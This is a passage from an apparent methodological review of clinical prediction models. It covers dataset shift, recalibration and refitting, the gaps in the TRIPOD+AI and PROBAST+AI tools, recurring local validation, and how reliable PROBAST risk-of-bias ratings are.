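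All three studies with worse discrimination used data from one Boston hospital, and two of them covered a change in the hospital's record system. After the change, the same measurement could appear under a new code that the model didn't recognize. Asking clinicians to group the variables by meaning helped, because the model then received the same information under both systems. Refitting the model on the previous year's data also protected its discrimination. Translating the codes automatically into a standard vocabulary did not help.

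Hospitals can find drift earlier by monitoring their models. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes checking each prediction as its outcome becomes known, an approach with a long history in economic forecasting. This assumes that the observed outcomes are a fair test of the predictions, which may not be true when the model guides treatment.

### Models that prevent the outcomes they predict

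Suppose hospital A starts treating every patient who has the marker, and the treatment prevents two thirds of the outcomes in this group. Their risk falls from 30% to 10%, the same as for patients without the marker. The model has helped doctors prevent 100 outcomes per 1,000 patients, and it still correctly identifies who would be at high risk without treatment. But its c-statistic is now 0.50 and its O:E ratio is 0.5, so it looks worthless.

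Updating the model on these data would be dangerous. A refitted model would predict 10% for everyone, doctors would stop treating the patients with the marker, and the 100 outcomes would return.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate the effect with a published model based on hospital records. They altered the patient data to simulate doctors treating more of the patients the model flagged and preventing some of the outcomes. The model itself did not change, but its measured AUROC dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective.

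The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. A hospital could hide the predictions for a random group of patients and test the model on them, but that may endanger them once doctors have come to rely on the model. It could track whether patients do better overall, but outcomes also depend on the season, other changes in care, and whether doctors trust the model. Researchers could add treatment to the model as a predictor, but that works only if the model includes everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Adding treatment can even make matters worse, because doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk.

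Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the outcomes that would have occurred without the model. Their method uses the effect of the treatment, and how many more patients get it because of the model, to estimate the model's effect on the overall outcome rate. This allows a correction to the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome:

> corrected PPV = observed PPV − (model's effect on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged)

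At hospital A, treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in half of the patients, so using the model lowers the overall outcome rate by 10 points. The observed PPV is 10%. The formula gives 0.10 − (−0.10)/0.50 = 0.30, or 30%, the true risk without treatment.

In simulations the method recovered the true performance, but it needs an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. If researchers get that estimate from ordinary patient records, they must assume they have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and they can't test that assumption. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not yet suit the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates its scores every 15 minutes.

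A model in use can also appear better than it is. The sepsis definition in the 2026 Epic study required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient with a doubtful infection may meet the definition, and the alert will count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They consider a large effect unlikely, because doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old version and the sepsis rate did not change when the hospitals introduced the new one.

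### Recalibration, revision and refitting

When a hospital has found that a model predicts badly, it can often correct the model without starting again. The simplest correction is recalibration, which adjusts the predictions and leaves the balance between the predictors alone:

> new log-odds = a + b × (old log-odds)

The hospital estimates a and b from its own patients, or estimates only a and keeps b at 1. At hospital C, an intercept of −0.85 nearly solves the problem. With both numbers free, a is −0.98 and b is 0.90, and the predictions become 15% and 5%, exactly the true risks. Going further means re-estimating the predictors' weights:

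| Method | What the hospital re-estimates | Problem it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration, intercept only | One number | Predictions are too high or too low across the board |
| Recalibration, intercept and slope | Two numbers | Predictions are also too extreme or too similar |
| Revision | Some of the weights | Some predictors have a different effect in the new patients |
| Refitting | The intercept and all the weights | Most predictors have a different effect |

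Researchers can also extend a model with new predictors. At hospital B, only this would raise the c-statistic, because the model is already calibrated there and refitting it would give the same two risks. Van Amsterdam similarly argues that a fall in a prognostic model's discrimination may not justify refitting, because a new case mix alone can cause it.

In the cardiovascular trials, Gulati and colleagues found that a new intercept reduced the average calibration error by a median of 57%, and a new intercept and slope by 97%. Re-estimating all the weights brought no further improvement. These gains may be slightly optimistic because the team updated and tested the models on the same trials. Even after complete re-estimation, more than 20% of the pairs still did worse than treating everyone or no one at thresholds of half or twice the average risk, because better calibration could not make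 up for weak discrimination.

In Guo and colleagues' review of drift studies, recalibration restored calibration in all seven studies that tried it, but often did not improve discrimination. This is expected, since recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change how patients are ranked. Refitting often improved calibration no more than recalibration did. It also needs more data, and a small hospital that re-estimates every weight may overfit the model. One research group therefore developed a procedure that compares several updating methods and picks the simplest one that shows no statistically significant difference in performance from the more complex ones.

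### Whether to find the cause first

All of these methods fit the model to the new data without explaining why the old predictions were wrong. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that researchers should look for the cause before adjusting the model. In their main example, one hospital develops a model to predict the return of cancer after surgery, and a second hospital finds it miscalibrated because its pathologists examine tumours differently. If the second hospital's methods are unusual, a version recalibrated there will predict worse than the original at most other hospitals. If the second hospital is about to adopt the first hospital's methods, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even for its own patients.

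Recalibration would also do harm at the hospital whose files miss one emergency admission in five. It would lower the small admission model's correct predictions to match the faulty files. The O:E ratio would rise from 0.8 to a perfect 1.0, but the model would now underestimate patients' true risk of admission.

Finding the cause can also help other hospitals. A model for prostate cancer underestimated risk in new groups of patients, and researchers traced part of the problem to how staff recorded family history. The model was developed with data from a trial where staff asked every participant about relatives with the disease. In ordinary practice, doctors may note only striking cases, such as a brother who died of it, so a recorded family history signals a higher risk than it did in the trial. Any hospital can check how its own staff record family history without collecting new outcome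 data.

Recalibrating a model separately at every site is often impractical. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds, so they see too few cases for a reliable local estimate. Recalibrating by region raises the problem of where to draw the boundaries. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that patients in London probably differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris.

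The problem with their advice is that investigations take time and may fail, while doctors go on using the predictions. The paper describes a patient who goes without preventive treatment because the model predicts a 2% risk of a heart attack when the true risk is 40%. A hospital that finds errors of this size shouldn't leave the model unchanged while it waits for an explanation. Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration as such, and they accept that a partial understanding of the cause may have to be enough.

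The hospital can reasonably start by checking for causes that would make recalibration harmful, especially faulty outcome records and treatment prompted by the model. If either explains the error, the hospital should correct the records or account for the treatment before changing the model. Otherwise, it can recalibrate provisionally and keep looking for the cause.

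## What the tools ask about shift, and what they leave out

No item in TRIPOD+AI and no question in PROBAST+AI mentions dataset shift or drift, and neither tool's glossary defines the terms. Many items are still relevant to shift, because authors who follow them have to say where, when and how they collected their data. A reader can compare these details with another hospital's patients and often tell whether the data there will differ from the study's.

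### Clues in a published study

These are the provisions most likely to reveal each kind of change:

| What changes | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | Data source and representativeness (5a), setting (6a), eligibility (6b), comparison of predictors with the development data (20c) | Data source (1.1), representative patients (1.3), applicability of participants |
| Frequency of the outcome | Numbers with and without the outcome (20a), comparison with the development data (20c) | Representative patients (1.3), applicability of participants |
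| Risk for similar patients | Treatments (6c), performance measures (12e, 23a), updating (12f, 24) | Performance measures (evaluation 4.7) |
| Measurement | Definitions (8a, 9b), differences between development and evaluation data (16) | Predictors available in time (2.4), applicability of predictors and outcome |
| Any of these, between hospitals or groups | Heterogeneity (12d, 23b), subgroup results (23a) | No specific question |
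| Any of these, over time | Dates (5b, 20b) | No specific question |

Item 20c is the most direct. It applies to studies that test a model on new patients, and authors must compare these patients with the development patients on the important predictors and the outcome. In the previous section's example, the model predicts a risk of 30% for patients with a blood marker and 10% for those without. At hospital B, 80% of patients have the marker, compared with 50% at hospital A, where researchers developed the model. A reader can work out how many outcomes the new mix should produce:

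> 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% = 26%

This matches the observed figure, so the mix of patients explains why outcomes are more common at B. At hospital C, half the patients have the marker, as at A, so the model predicts outcomes in 20% of C's patients, but only 10% have one. Either similar patients have a lower risk at C, or C's records miss half the outcomes. Authors must also list differences between the two datasets in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors (16), which may help the reader decide which explanation is right.

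Real models have many predictors, and a table of separate averages doesn't show how often particular values occur together. The O:E ratio takes this into account, because it adds up the predicted risks of individual patients. But authors who report only the c-statistic can still follow TRIPOD+AI, and their readers would miss the error at C.

The comparison in item 20c also requires the developers to have published a description of their own patients, so a team testing a company's model may have nothing to compare with. Even a full comparison covers only two past datasets, so a hospital considering the model has to add figures for its own patients.

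Setting and eligibility criteria are a weaker guide, because hospitals with the same criteria can still have different kinds of patients. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The mean age of patients at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and patients' ages and tumour sizes differed even between cancer centres within Italy. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at cancer centres and 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher c-statistic at the cancer centres.

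Readers can work out how old the data are from the dates of data collection (5b), but they have to judge for themselves what has changed since. The same paper gives the example of EuroSCORE, a model for death in hospital after heart surgery, which researchers tested on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that time the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because patients were getting older, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The O:E ratio therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37, although the c-statistic showed no steady decline. Even a complete and unbiased report of a test in 2001 would have badly misled a surgeon in 2011. PROBAST+AI has no question about the age of the data, so an assessor has to raise it under representativeness or applicability.

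Authors must also describe patients' treatments and how the analysis handled them (6c), because treatment can make risk differ between patients with the same predictor values. But no item covers whether doctors were already acting on the model's predictions during the study, which can make a good model appear to predict poorly.

Differences in measurement are harder to spot in a written report. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, 40 clinicians recorded whether each patient was using hormonal therapy. About 20% of the variation in the answers came from systematic differences between clinicians, and a later survey found that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Question 2.1 in PROBAST+AI covers this problem by asking whether researchers defined and assessed the predictors in a similar way for all participants. But the answer would also be "yes" if a hospital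 switched every patient to a cheaper test, because all of them would still be assessed in the same way. The assessor would have to record that change as a concern about applicability.

Some models rely on information that nobody listed as a predictor. One team trained a neural network to recognize hip fractures on X-rays from several sites, and it had a c-statistic of 0.78 in the test data. This fell to 0.67 when the team compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, pain and other characteristics. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they were also matched on details such as the scanner and the priority of the order. The network had apparently learned how hospitals handle patients they suspect of having a fracture, so it could fail at a hospital with different routines. Readers could not learn of this risk from even a complete report of the original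 test unless the researchers had looked for it.

Question 2.4 is about whether the predictors will be available when doctors use the model, which can differ between research data and live data. Researchers often work with finished records that include all the laboratory results, but on the ward the model runs on incomplete records, as the Epic Sepsis Model does in the first hour of care.

With results for subgroups (23a), another hospital can reweight a model's performance to its own mix of patients, as in the earlier example with patients over 80. Reports of model updating (12f and 24) help measure the shift. If a paper reports that hospital C had to lower the intercept by 0.85, readers know how far off the predictions were. But authors have to describe updating only if they did any. They must also discuss the study's limitations and how these affect generalisability (26), and suggest next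 steps for research on the model's applicability (27c), but they can do both in a sentence.

### Variation between hospitals

TRIPOD+AI doesn't require researchers to study variation between hospitals. Authors describe "if and how" they handled it (item 12d) and report results "if examined" (item 23b). A study of fifty hospitals can therefore report one overall c-statistic and still follow the checklist.

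Both items refer to TRIPOD-Cluster, which is more demanding. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a separate checklist for data from several clusters, such as hospitals, countries or earlier studies. Its examples include the database behind QRISK3, with about 10.5 million patients from 1,309 general practices. Patients in the same cluster tend to be more alike than patients from different ones, partly because the same staff look after them in similar ways.

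TRIPOD-Cluster has 19 main items, including ten subitems that the 2015 checklist lacked. Researchers must report performance in each cluster as well as overall (13a), and any results on how much it varies between clusters (13b). They must also explain how they handled variation in the model's parameter values (8c), and whether it led them to drop predictors or clusters (12a). They assess the risk of bias in each cluster, for example with PROBAST (7b and 11), so that the average doesn't hide poor data from one hospital. Researchers can avoid these requirements by not accounting for clusters. Debray and colleagues recommend that such studies say so and follow the original TRIPOD checklist. This means that the least informative studies have the least to report, though the recommendation is reasonable when the data don't identify the hospitals.

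Authors who want detailed guidance on these items need TRIPOD-Cluster's explanatory document. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines, tells TRIPOD+AI users to rely on the 2015 explanatory paper until a new one is available, but the 2015 checklist did not cover variation between clusters.

Variation in the model's parameters can mean, for example, that baseline risk differs between hospitals. A random-effects model allows for this by giving each hospital its own intercept and estimating how widely the intercepts spread. Suppose the small admission model's intercept averages −5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between hospitals. The 70-year-old without a prior admission then has a risk of 18% at an average hospital, 27% at a hospital one standard deviation above the average, and 12% at a hospital one standard deviation below. A new hospital can't estimate its own intercept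 until it has outcome data, so its doctors need to know the spread as well as the average.

Researchers with data from several hospitals can measure how performance varies by using internal-external cross-validation:

1. Set aside one hospital.
2. Build the model from the data of all the others, repeating every modelling step.
3. Test that model on the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat until each hospital has had its turn.

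The final model uses the data from every hospital. The procedure is internal because all the data belong to the development study, and external because each test uses a hospital that contributed no data to the model being tested. In the Parkinson's study from the previous section, the team could run this test at only one of the three sites, because the other two had no pairs of patients and healthy controls to rank.

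The spread of the results matters more to a new hospital than the average. Suppose the c-statistic averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between hospitals after allowing for chance. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of hospitals fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

> 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.04 = 0.67 to 0.83

This is an approximate prediction interval, the range that will probably contain a new hospital's result. A confidence interval for the average can be much narrower. With 100 such hospitals, each with a precise result, it would run from about 0.74 to 0.76. TRIPOD+AI requires confidence intervals (item 23a) but not prediction intervals. A reader who mistakes one for the other will expect far too little variation. With only ten hospitals, the average and the spread are uncertain, so the prediction interval widens to about 0.65 to 0.85.

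Intervals from real data can be even wider. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a test of a model that predicts death from COVID-19 in hospital, using 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The c-statistic averaged 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The O:E ratio averaged 0.65, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might have anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many. On average, the model ranked patients fairly well but predicted too many deaths. Lowering its predictions everywhere would do harm at a hospital where they are already too low.

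If all the hospitals in an internal-external cross-validation belong to one network with one record system, the differences in model performance between them are weak evidence of how the model would perform at hospitals elsewhere. They are no evidence of how it would perform in later years unless the researchers hold out time periods as well as hospitals.

### Why a low risk of bias does not show robustness

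A hospital choosing a model might reason that a study with a low risk of bias has shown the model to be sound, so the model should work well on its own wards. The conclusion doesn't follow:

1. A low rating means that the study's performance figures are probably right for the population and period it sampled.
2. Dataset shift is a difference between that population or period and the one in which doctors use the model.
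3. The rating therefore gives no assurance about performance after a shift.

Suppose the study at hospital A had no flaws. Its O:E ratio of 1.0 is correct, and the study would get a low risk-of-bias rating under PROBAST+AI. At hospital C, the same model has an O:E ratio of 0.5.

The applicability rating is meant to catch such cases, but it catches only some, such as when a GP wants to use a model from a specialist clinic. Hospital C has the same mix of patients as A, measures the marker in the same way and needs predictions of the same outcome. An assessor there would therefore have low concern about participants, predictors and outcome. The study would get the best possible ratings for both bias and applicability, and the model would still predict twice the true risk for C's patients. The assessor could not detect this from the paper, because the difference shows only in C's own outcomes.

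PROBAST+AI's exception for large datasets leads to the same conclusion. Moons and colleagues sometimes allow an overall rating of low risk for a model that nobody has tested on outside patients. If a team had data on 500,000 patients from hospital A and used bootstrapping properly, the estimate of the model's performance there would be excellent, and a low rating would be right by PROBAST's definition of bias. But the estimate would include no patients from anywhere else. The exception is therefore defensible only if a low rating is taken to mean that the estimate is reliable for hospital A, rather than that the model performs well everywhere.

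A low risk-of-bias rating is still useful because it means overfitting and data leakage are less likely to have inflated the reported performance. A model with inflated figures will perform worse than reported at every hospital, and dataset shift can lower its performance further. A high rating doesn't show that a model is fragile, because a team may test a robust model badly or leave out calibration.

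### What neither tool requires

Neither tool requires external validation. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers developing a model report how they validated it internally (item 12c) and whether the study also evaluates the model (item 4). In PROBAST+AI, the first analysis question in the evaluation part is whether the researchers avoided relying on apparent performance alone, and internal validation is enough for a "yes". The rating rules do encourage external validation.

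There is a case against requiring an external validation in every paper that presents a new model, as some journals do. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* questions this policy. Researchers under such a rule may look for one setting where their model does well and report only that. The paper also criticizes the habit of calling a model validated once its c-statistic passes 0.7 or 0.8, a standard with no scientific basis.

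The tools also leave out what happens after publication. No item or question covers a plan to monitor the model or a date for testing it again. TRIPOD+AI's item on next steps (27c) is about future research, not clinical use. Moons and colleagues acknowledge that the final test of a model's fairness comes when hospitals use it in daily care, but none of their 34 questions is about that stage.

One defence of these omissions is that each tool covers a study with a limited duration. Researchers who publish a model in 2026 don't control which hospitals will use it in 2029 or what treatments those hospitals will offer, and a checklist can't make them monitor future patients there. Both tools also set a minimum, and Collins and colleagues expect authors to report more than the checklist requires.

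This defence is stronger for TRIPOD+AI than for PROBAST+AI, whose intended users include hospitals and regulators deciding whether to put a model into use. Even for TRIPOD+AI it is incomplete, because two items already cover use after publication. Developers must say how to handle missing or poor-quality inputs (27a) and how much expertise users need (27b). A further item could require them to say which changes should prompt a new test. The developers of the admission model, for example, could name a new record system or a change in admission policy. They would be well placed to do this because they know which predictors carry the most weight and how the hospital recorded them.

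### The case for recurring local validation

If a single study is only a snapshot, the model needs continued testing. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends a local validation study before a hospital adopts a model, followed by monitoring and, where necessary, updating. Its example is a group of models for acute kidney injury, built with data from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals. When researchers tested the models on admissions up to 2012, the c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common. This happened with every method the researchers had used, from logistic regression to neural networks. According to the paper, external studies at many sites are still valuable because they show how much a model's performance varies.

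Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue for a different standard test in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). They object that researchers often choose external datasets for convenience. Many models also use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order, and there is no reason to expect these facts to mean the same thing everywhere. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, the team would want an explanation. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as a tacit admission that one model will not suit all hospitals.

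Under their proposal, a hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions without showing them to doctors, and compares the predictions with patients' outcomes. The hospital adjusts the model to these data, puts it into use and repeats the test at intervals. Companies in other industries already maintain their machine learning systems in a similar way.

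*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that supports the need for local work. A model that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth had performed well, but its AUROC was only 0.60 in an external validation on 87,662 deliveries. Refitting the model to the new data raised its AUROC to 0.75. The case is also a reason to keep doing external validation, which is how researchers discovered the problem.

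Recurring local validation is hardest for small hospitals, which need it most. A hospital where 5% of patients have the outcome needs 2,000 to 4,000 patients for each test to reach the usual minimum of 100 to 200 outcomes. Suppose a small hospital expects 20 outcomes in a year and observes 25. Its O:E ratio is 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.85, so the model could be overestimating risk or badly underestimating it. A hospital ten times the size with the same ratio would have an interval of 1.10 to 1.41 and could be fairly sure that the predictions were too low. Youssef and colleagues say that even a little local data can help to adapt a model. That may be true, but the hospital would need more data to check whether the adaptation worked.

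The wait for outcomes is another obstacle. Silent mode suits a sepsis model because its predictions can be checked within days. The PREVENT-ASCVD equations predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and nobody can run them silently for a decade before using them. A clinic could test them on patients it first saw ten years ago, but the results would reflect the care of that time.

Youssef and colleagues also expect local validation to show whether a model is useful in practice. But once doctors act on the model's predictions, comparing those predictions with outcomes can't show this, for the reasons given in the previous section.

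The disagreement is narrower than the title of Youssef and colleagues' paper suggests. Both sides want a hospital to test a model locally before adopting it and to check it regularly afterwards, and neither trusts a single favourable result from elsewhere. They differ over what external studies are for. Hospitals have to decide which models to test locally, and a small hospital may never have enough patients to run its own test. In both cases, studies that report how much a model's performance varies across many hospitals seem indispensable, so it makes more sense to add recurring local validation to external validation than to replace external validation with it.

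### Rules and methods outside the tools

Obligations to monitor a model after its release come mainly from regulators. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe three sets of rules that bear on clinical models:

- The US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 action plan for medical software introduces predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify a model and check the result.
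- A 2024 rule from the American federal office for health information technology requires decision-support tools to show clinicians their inputs, their logic and their performance in subgroups.
- The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, classes AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk. Suppliers face a conformity assessment and duties of transparency and human oversight.

The change control plans come closest to addressing shift, because they let a company update a model as patients and care change. The AI Act also provides for suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Practice appears to lag well behind these provisions. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than 90% of the AI tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration have no prospective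 surveillance.

RISED is a proposed set of numerical tests for a hospital or company to run before a model goes into use. One test encodes the same clinical facts in different ways, as different record systems might, and counts how often the model's decision changes. Other tests compare performance between groups of patients and measure how many decisions change when the threshold moves. Each test returns a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result, whereas TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI set no numerical standard.

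Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to seven datasets. On records from 99,492 diabetic patients in American hospitals, the model's decisions hardly changed with the encoding, but the AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups of patients, and moving the threshold changed up to 49% of decisions. The worst threshold result, 64%, came from a 2024 health survey that had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. A similar change in measurement could occur in hospital records. The tests can expose such weaknesses early, but they use existing data, so they can't detect a later change in treatment or in the patients. Fixed pass marks are also open to the same criticism as the 0.7 rule for the c-statistic, unless they reflect the decision at hand.

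Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues estimate the effect of acting on a model's predictions, which ordinary monitoring does not measure. They use a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the treatment threshold with those just below it. These patients have nearly the same predicted risk, but only those above the threshold get the treatment, so a difference in their later outcomes estimates the treatment's effect.

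The usual version of this design assumes that the model and the threshold never change. When a hospital updates either, earlier patients' results influence later patients' scores, and a 10% score in January may not mean the same as one in June. To solve this, the team calculates the score each patient would have had under every version of the model and threshold, and compares patients whose whole sets of scores are similar.

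In one simulation, a clinic referred patients to a prevention programme if their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeded 10%. After the first 400 patients, it adjusted the threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals at 30%, and the threshold settled at around 18%. The true effect of referral at the final threshold was a 24.7 percentage point increase in attendance. The method estimated 24.0, with a confidence interval of 19.3 to 28.8.

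So far the team has tested the method only in simulations. It requires doctors to follow the threshold strictly, which they may not do, and it measures the effect only for patients close to the threshold. Within those limits, a hospital could use it to check whether a model still improves care after several updates, even when treatment has made the model's O:E ratio and c-statistic impossible to interpret.

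## Whether PROBAST ratings are reliable and informative

A hospital that relies on a PROBAST rating assumes that another careful assessor would have given the same rating, and that the rating helps predict how well the model will perform in new patients. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but their results on agreement between assessors look contradictory, partly because they measured agreement in different ways.

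### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of studies that two assessors rate the same. But if both rate nearly everything high risk, they will usually agree even if they pick the exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each assessor uses each rating.

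Suppose two assessors each rate 92 of 100 models high risk and eight low. They agree on 87 of the high ratings and three of the low ones, so their raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 85%, so kappa is only 0.32. If each had rated half the models high risk and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer measures that avoid it. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) calculates chance agreement as if every rating were equally common. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that stays low when one rating dominates.

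| | Half of the models rated high risk | 92% rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The low kappa is partly an artefact, but it also reflects real disagreement. Of the eight models that the first assessor rates low risk, the second agrees on only three. This matters to anyone trying to pick out the few sound models, and neither PABAK nor AC1 would show it.

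### Do assessors agree?

*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues, 2023) has the largest collection of PROBAST ratings, taken from 139 systematic reviews. Scores for each domain came from 85 reviews covering 2,477 studies, and scores for each signalling question came from 54 reviews covering 2,458 studies. Agreement between assessors (kappa) ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 for the domains and from −0.14 to 0.49 for the questions, so on some questions assessors agreed less often than expected by chance.

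Kaul, Damen and Wynants (2025) found higher agreement among ratings from a review of COVID-19 models. More than 30 experts, working in 27 pairs, produced 2,167 assessments of 760 models. Agreement on the overall rating, measured by PABAK, was 0.82 for development studies (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.89) and 0.78 for validation studies (0.68 to 0.88). It was lower for domains and individual questions.

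Much of the contrast may come from the choice of measure. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021), two reviewers rated each of 102 models. They agreed on 90% of the overall ratings, but kappa was only 0.33, almost exactly as in the example above. The PABAK of 0.82 for Kaul's experts corresponds to raw agreement of 91% with two rating categories or 88% with three, so they agreed on the overall rating about as often as Venema's reviewers did.

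Kaul and colleagues suggest that their assessors agreed more than those in earlier research because the team decided in advance how to handle certain questions and held well-structured consensus meetings. The advance decisions are the more convincing explanation. The team measured agreement before the meetings, which changed some answers to individual questions but never an overall rating. At most, assessors could have learned from early meetings to judge later studies more alike.

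The kappa paradox can't explain all the poor results. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (2023), six people who had never used PROBAST, including epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts, rated 20 studies with only the published guidance. Agreement on the overall rating was just 0.07 as measured by AC1, which the paradox does not affect. On average, two raters gave the same rating to between 38% and 63% of studies, depending on the domain.

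The raters then went through every question together, discussed their disagreements in two four-hour meetings, and wrote a manual of decision rules for melanoma studies. On the next 22 studies, AC1 for the overall rating rose by 0.41, to about 0.48. Agreement on the outcome and analysis domains also improved, but agreement on participants and predictors hardly changed. There was no comparison group that kept rating without training, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

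Reviewers on a well-trained team may agree with each other but not with reviewers on other teams. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* points out that each group develops its own standard through discussion, and another group may settle on a different one. For example, the two reviewers in *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment* (2026) had a kappa of 0.78 across 19 studies of patients with disease of the brain's small blood vessels. This shows that they applied PROBAST in much the same way, but not that two other reviewers would have given those studies the same ratings. If a review publishes its decision rules with its ratings, readers can at least see which standard it used.

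Low agreement between assessors is common with tools of this kind. The melanoma paper cites AC1 values from −0.2 to 0.6 for ROBIS, which assesses systematic reviews. In *Agreement testing of AMSTAR-PF, a tool for quality appraisal of systematic reviews* (2026), 14 appraisers tried a new tool for reviews of prognostic factors, and their agreement on the overall rating was 0.46. Judging a study's methods takes expertise and leaves room for opinion with any tool.

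### Do ratings predict performance in new patients?

Venema and colleagues tested this with cardiovascular models from the Tufts registry, published between 1990 and March 2015. Two reviewers rated 102 models without knowing how the models had performed in later tests. After settling their disagreements, they rated 98 at high risk of bias and four at low risk. The team then used a six-question short form to rate all 556 models in the registry that had at least one external validation. They rated 527 at high risk, 20 at low risk and nine as unclear.

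To compare a model's original c-statistic with its c-statistic in new patients, the team calculated a percentage change:

> change = (new c − original c) / (original c − 0.5) × 100%

The change in c-statistic is expressed as a percentage of the original model's margin over chance (0.5), so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a 50% loss. The original and validation c-statistics were both available for 1,147 validations. The median change was −0.9% for models at low risk of bias and −11.7% for those at high risk. If the original c-statistic were 0.80, these changes would lower it to 0.797 and 0.765 in new patients.

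The low-risk figure is uncertain because it comes from only 28 validations of 20 models, compared with 1,113 validations of high-risk models. Differences between populations could also explain part of the gap. The team called a validation "related" if its patients and outcomes closely matched those in the original study. Among the validations assessed for relatedness, 20 of 26 (77%) were related for low-risk models, compared with 599 of 1,022 (59%) for high-risk models.

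| | Low-risk models: median change (validations) | High-risk models: median change (validations) |
|---|---|---|
| All validations | −0.9% (28) | −11.7% (1,113) |
| Related | −1.4% (20) | −8.8% (599) |
| Distantly related | +4.2% (6) | −17.4% (423) |

The gap is narrower among related validations but does not disappear. In a regression analysis, the average difference between models at low and high risk of bias was 14.7 percentage points. It fell only to 13.2 after adjustment for relatedness, and was 16.8 (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6) after adjustment for many other characteristics of the models and validations. Each year between development and validation was associated with a further loss of 1.2 points, so a delay of 14 years was associated with about the same loss as a high risk of bias.

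These adjustments can't rule out an effect of case mix. Two groups of patients can meet the same entry criteria and still differ in how varied they are, which affects the c-statistic. Measuring this requires data on individual patients. Gulati and colleagues had such data for the cardiovascular trials described earlier, and attributed about half the loss of discrimination to case mix. But case mix could explain the gap between ratings only if it narrowed more for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, which is possible but unproven.

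### A worse model or an inflated score?

A large fall in the c-statistic may mean that a model is poor, or only that its original c-statistic was too high. A study of models for patients with moderate or severe brain injuries helps distinguish these explanations. In *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) assessed ten papers describing the development of 18 models, and collected 245 external validations. They rated six papers at high risk of bias, two at low risk and two as unclear.

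| Risk of bias in the development paper | Validations | Median c-statistic at development | Median c-statistic at external validation | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
| High | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

Retel Helmrich and colleagues conclude that better methods go with better performance in new patients, but their medians support a narrower conclusion. Models at high risk of bias ranked new patients almost as well as low-risk models (0.79 against 0.80), and models at unclear risk did best. The high-risk models differed in their original score, which was 0.86. The rating was a good warning not to trust that score, which is its purpose, but a poor guide to which model would rank new patients best.

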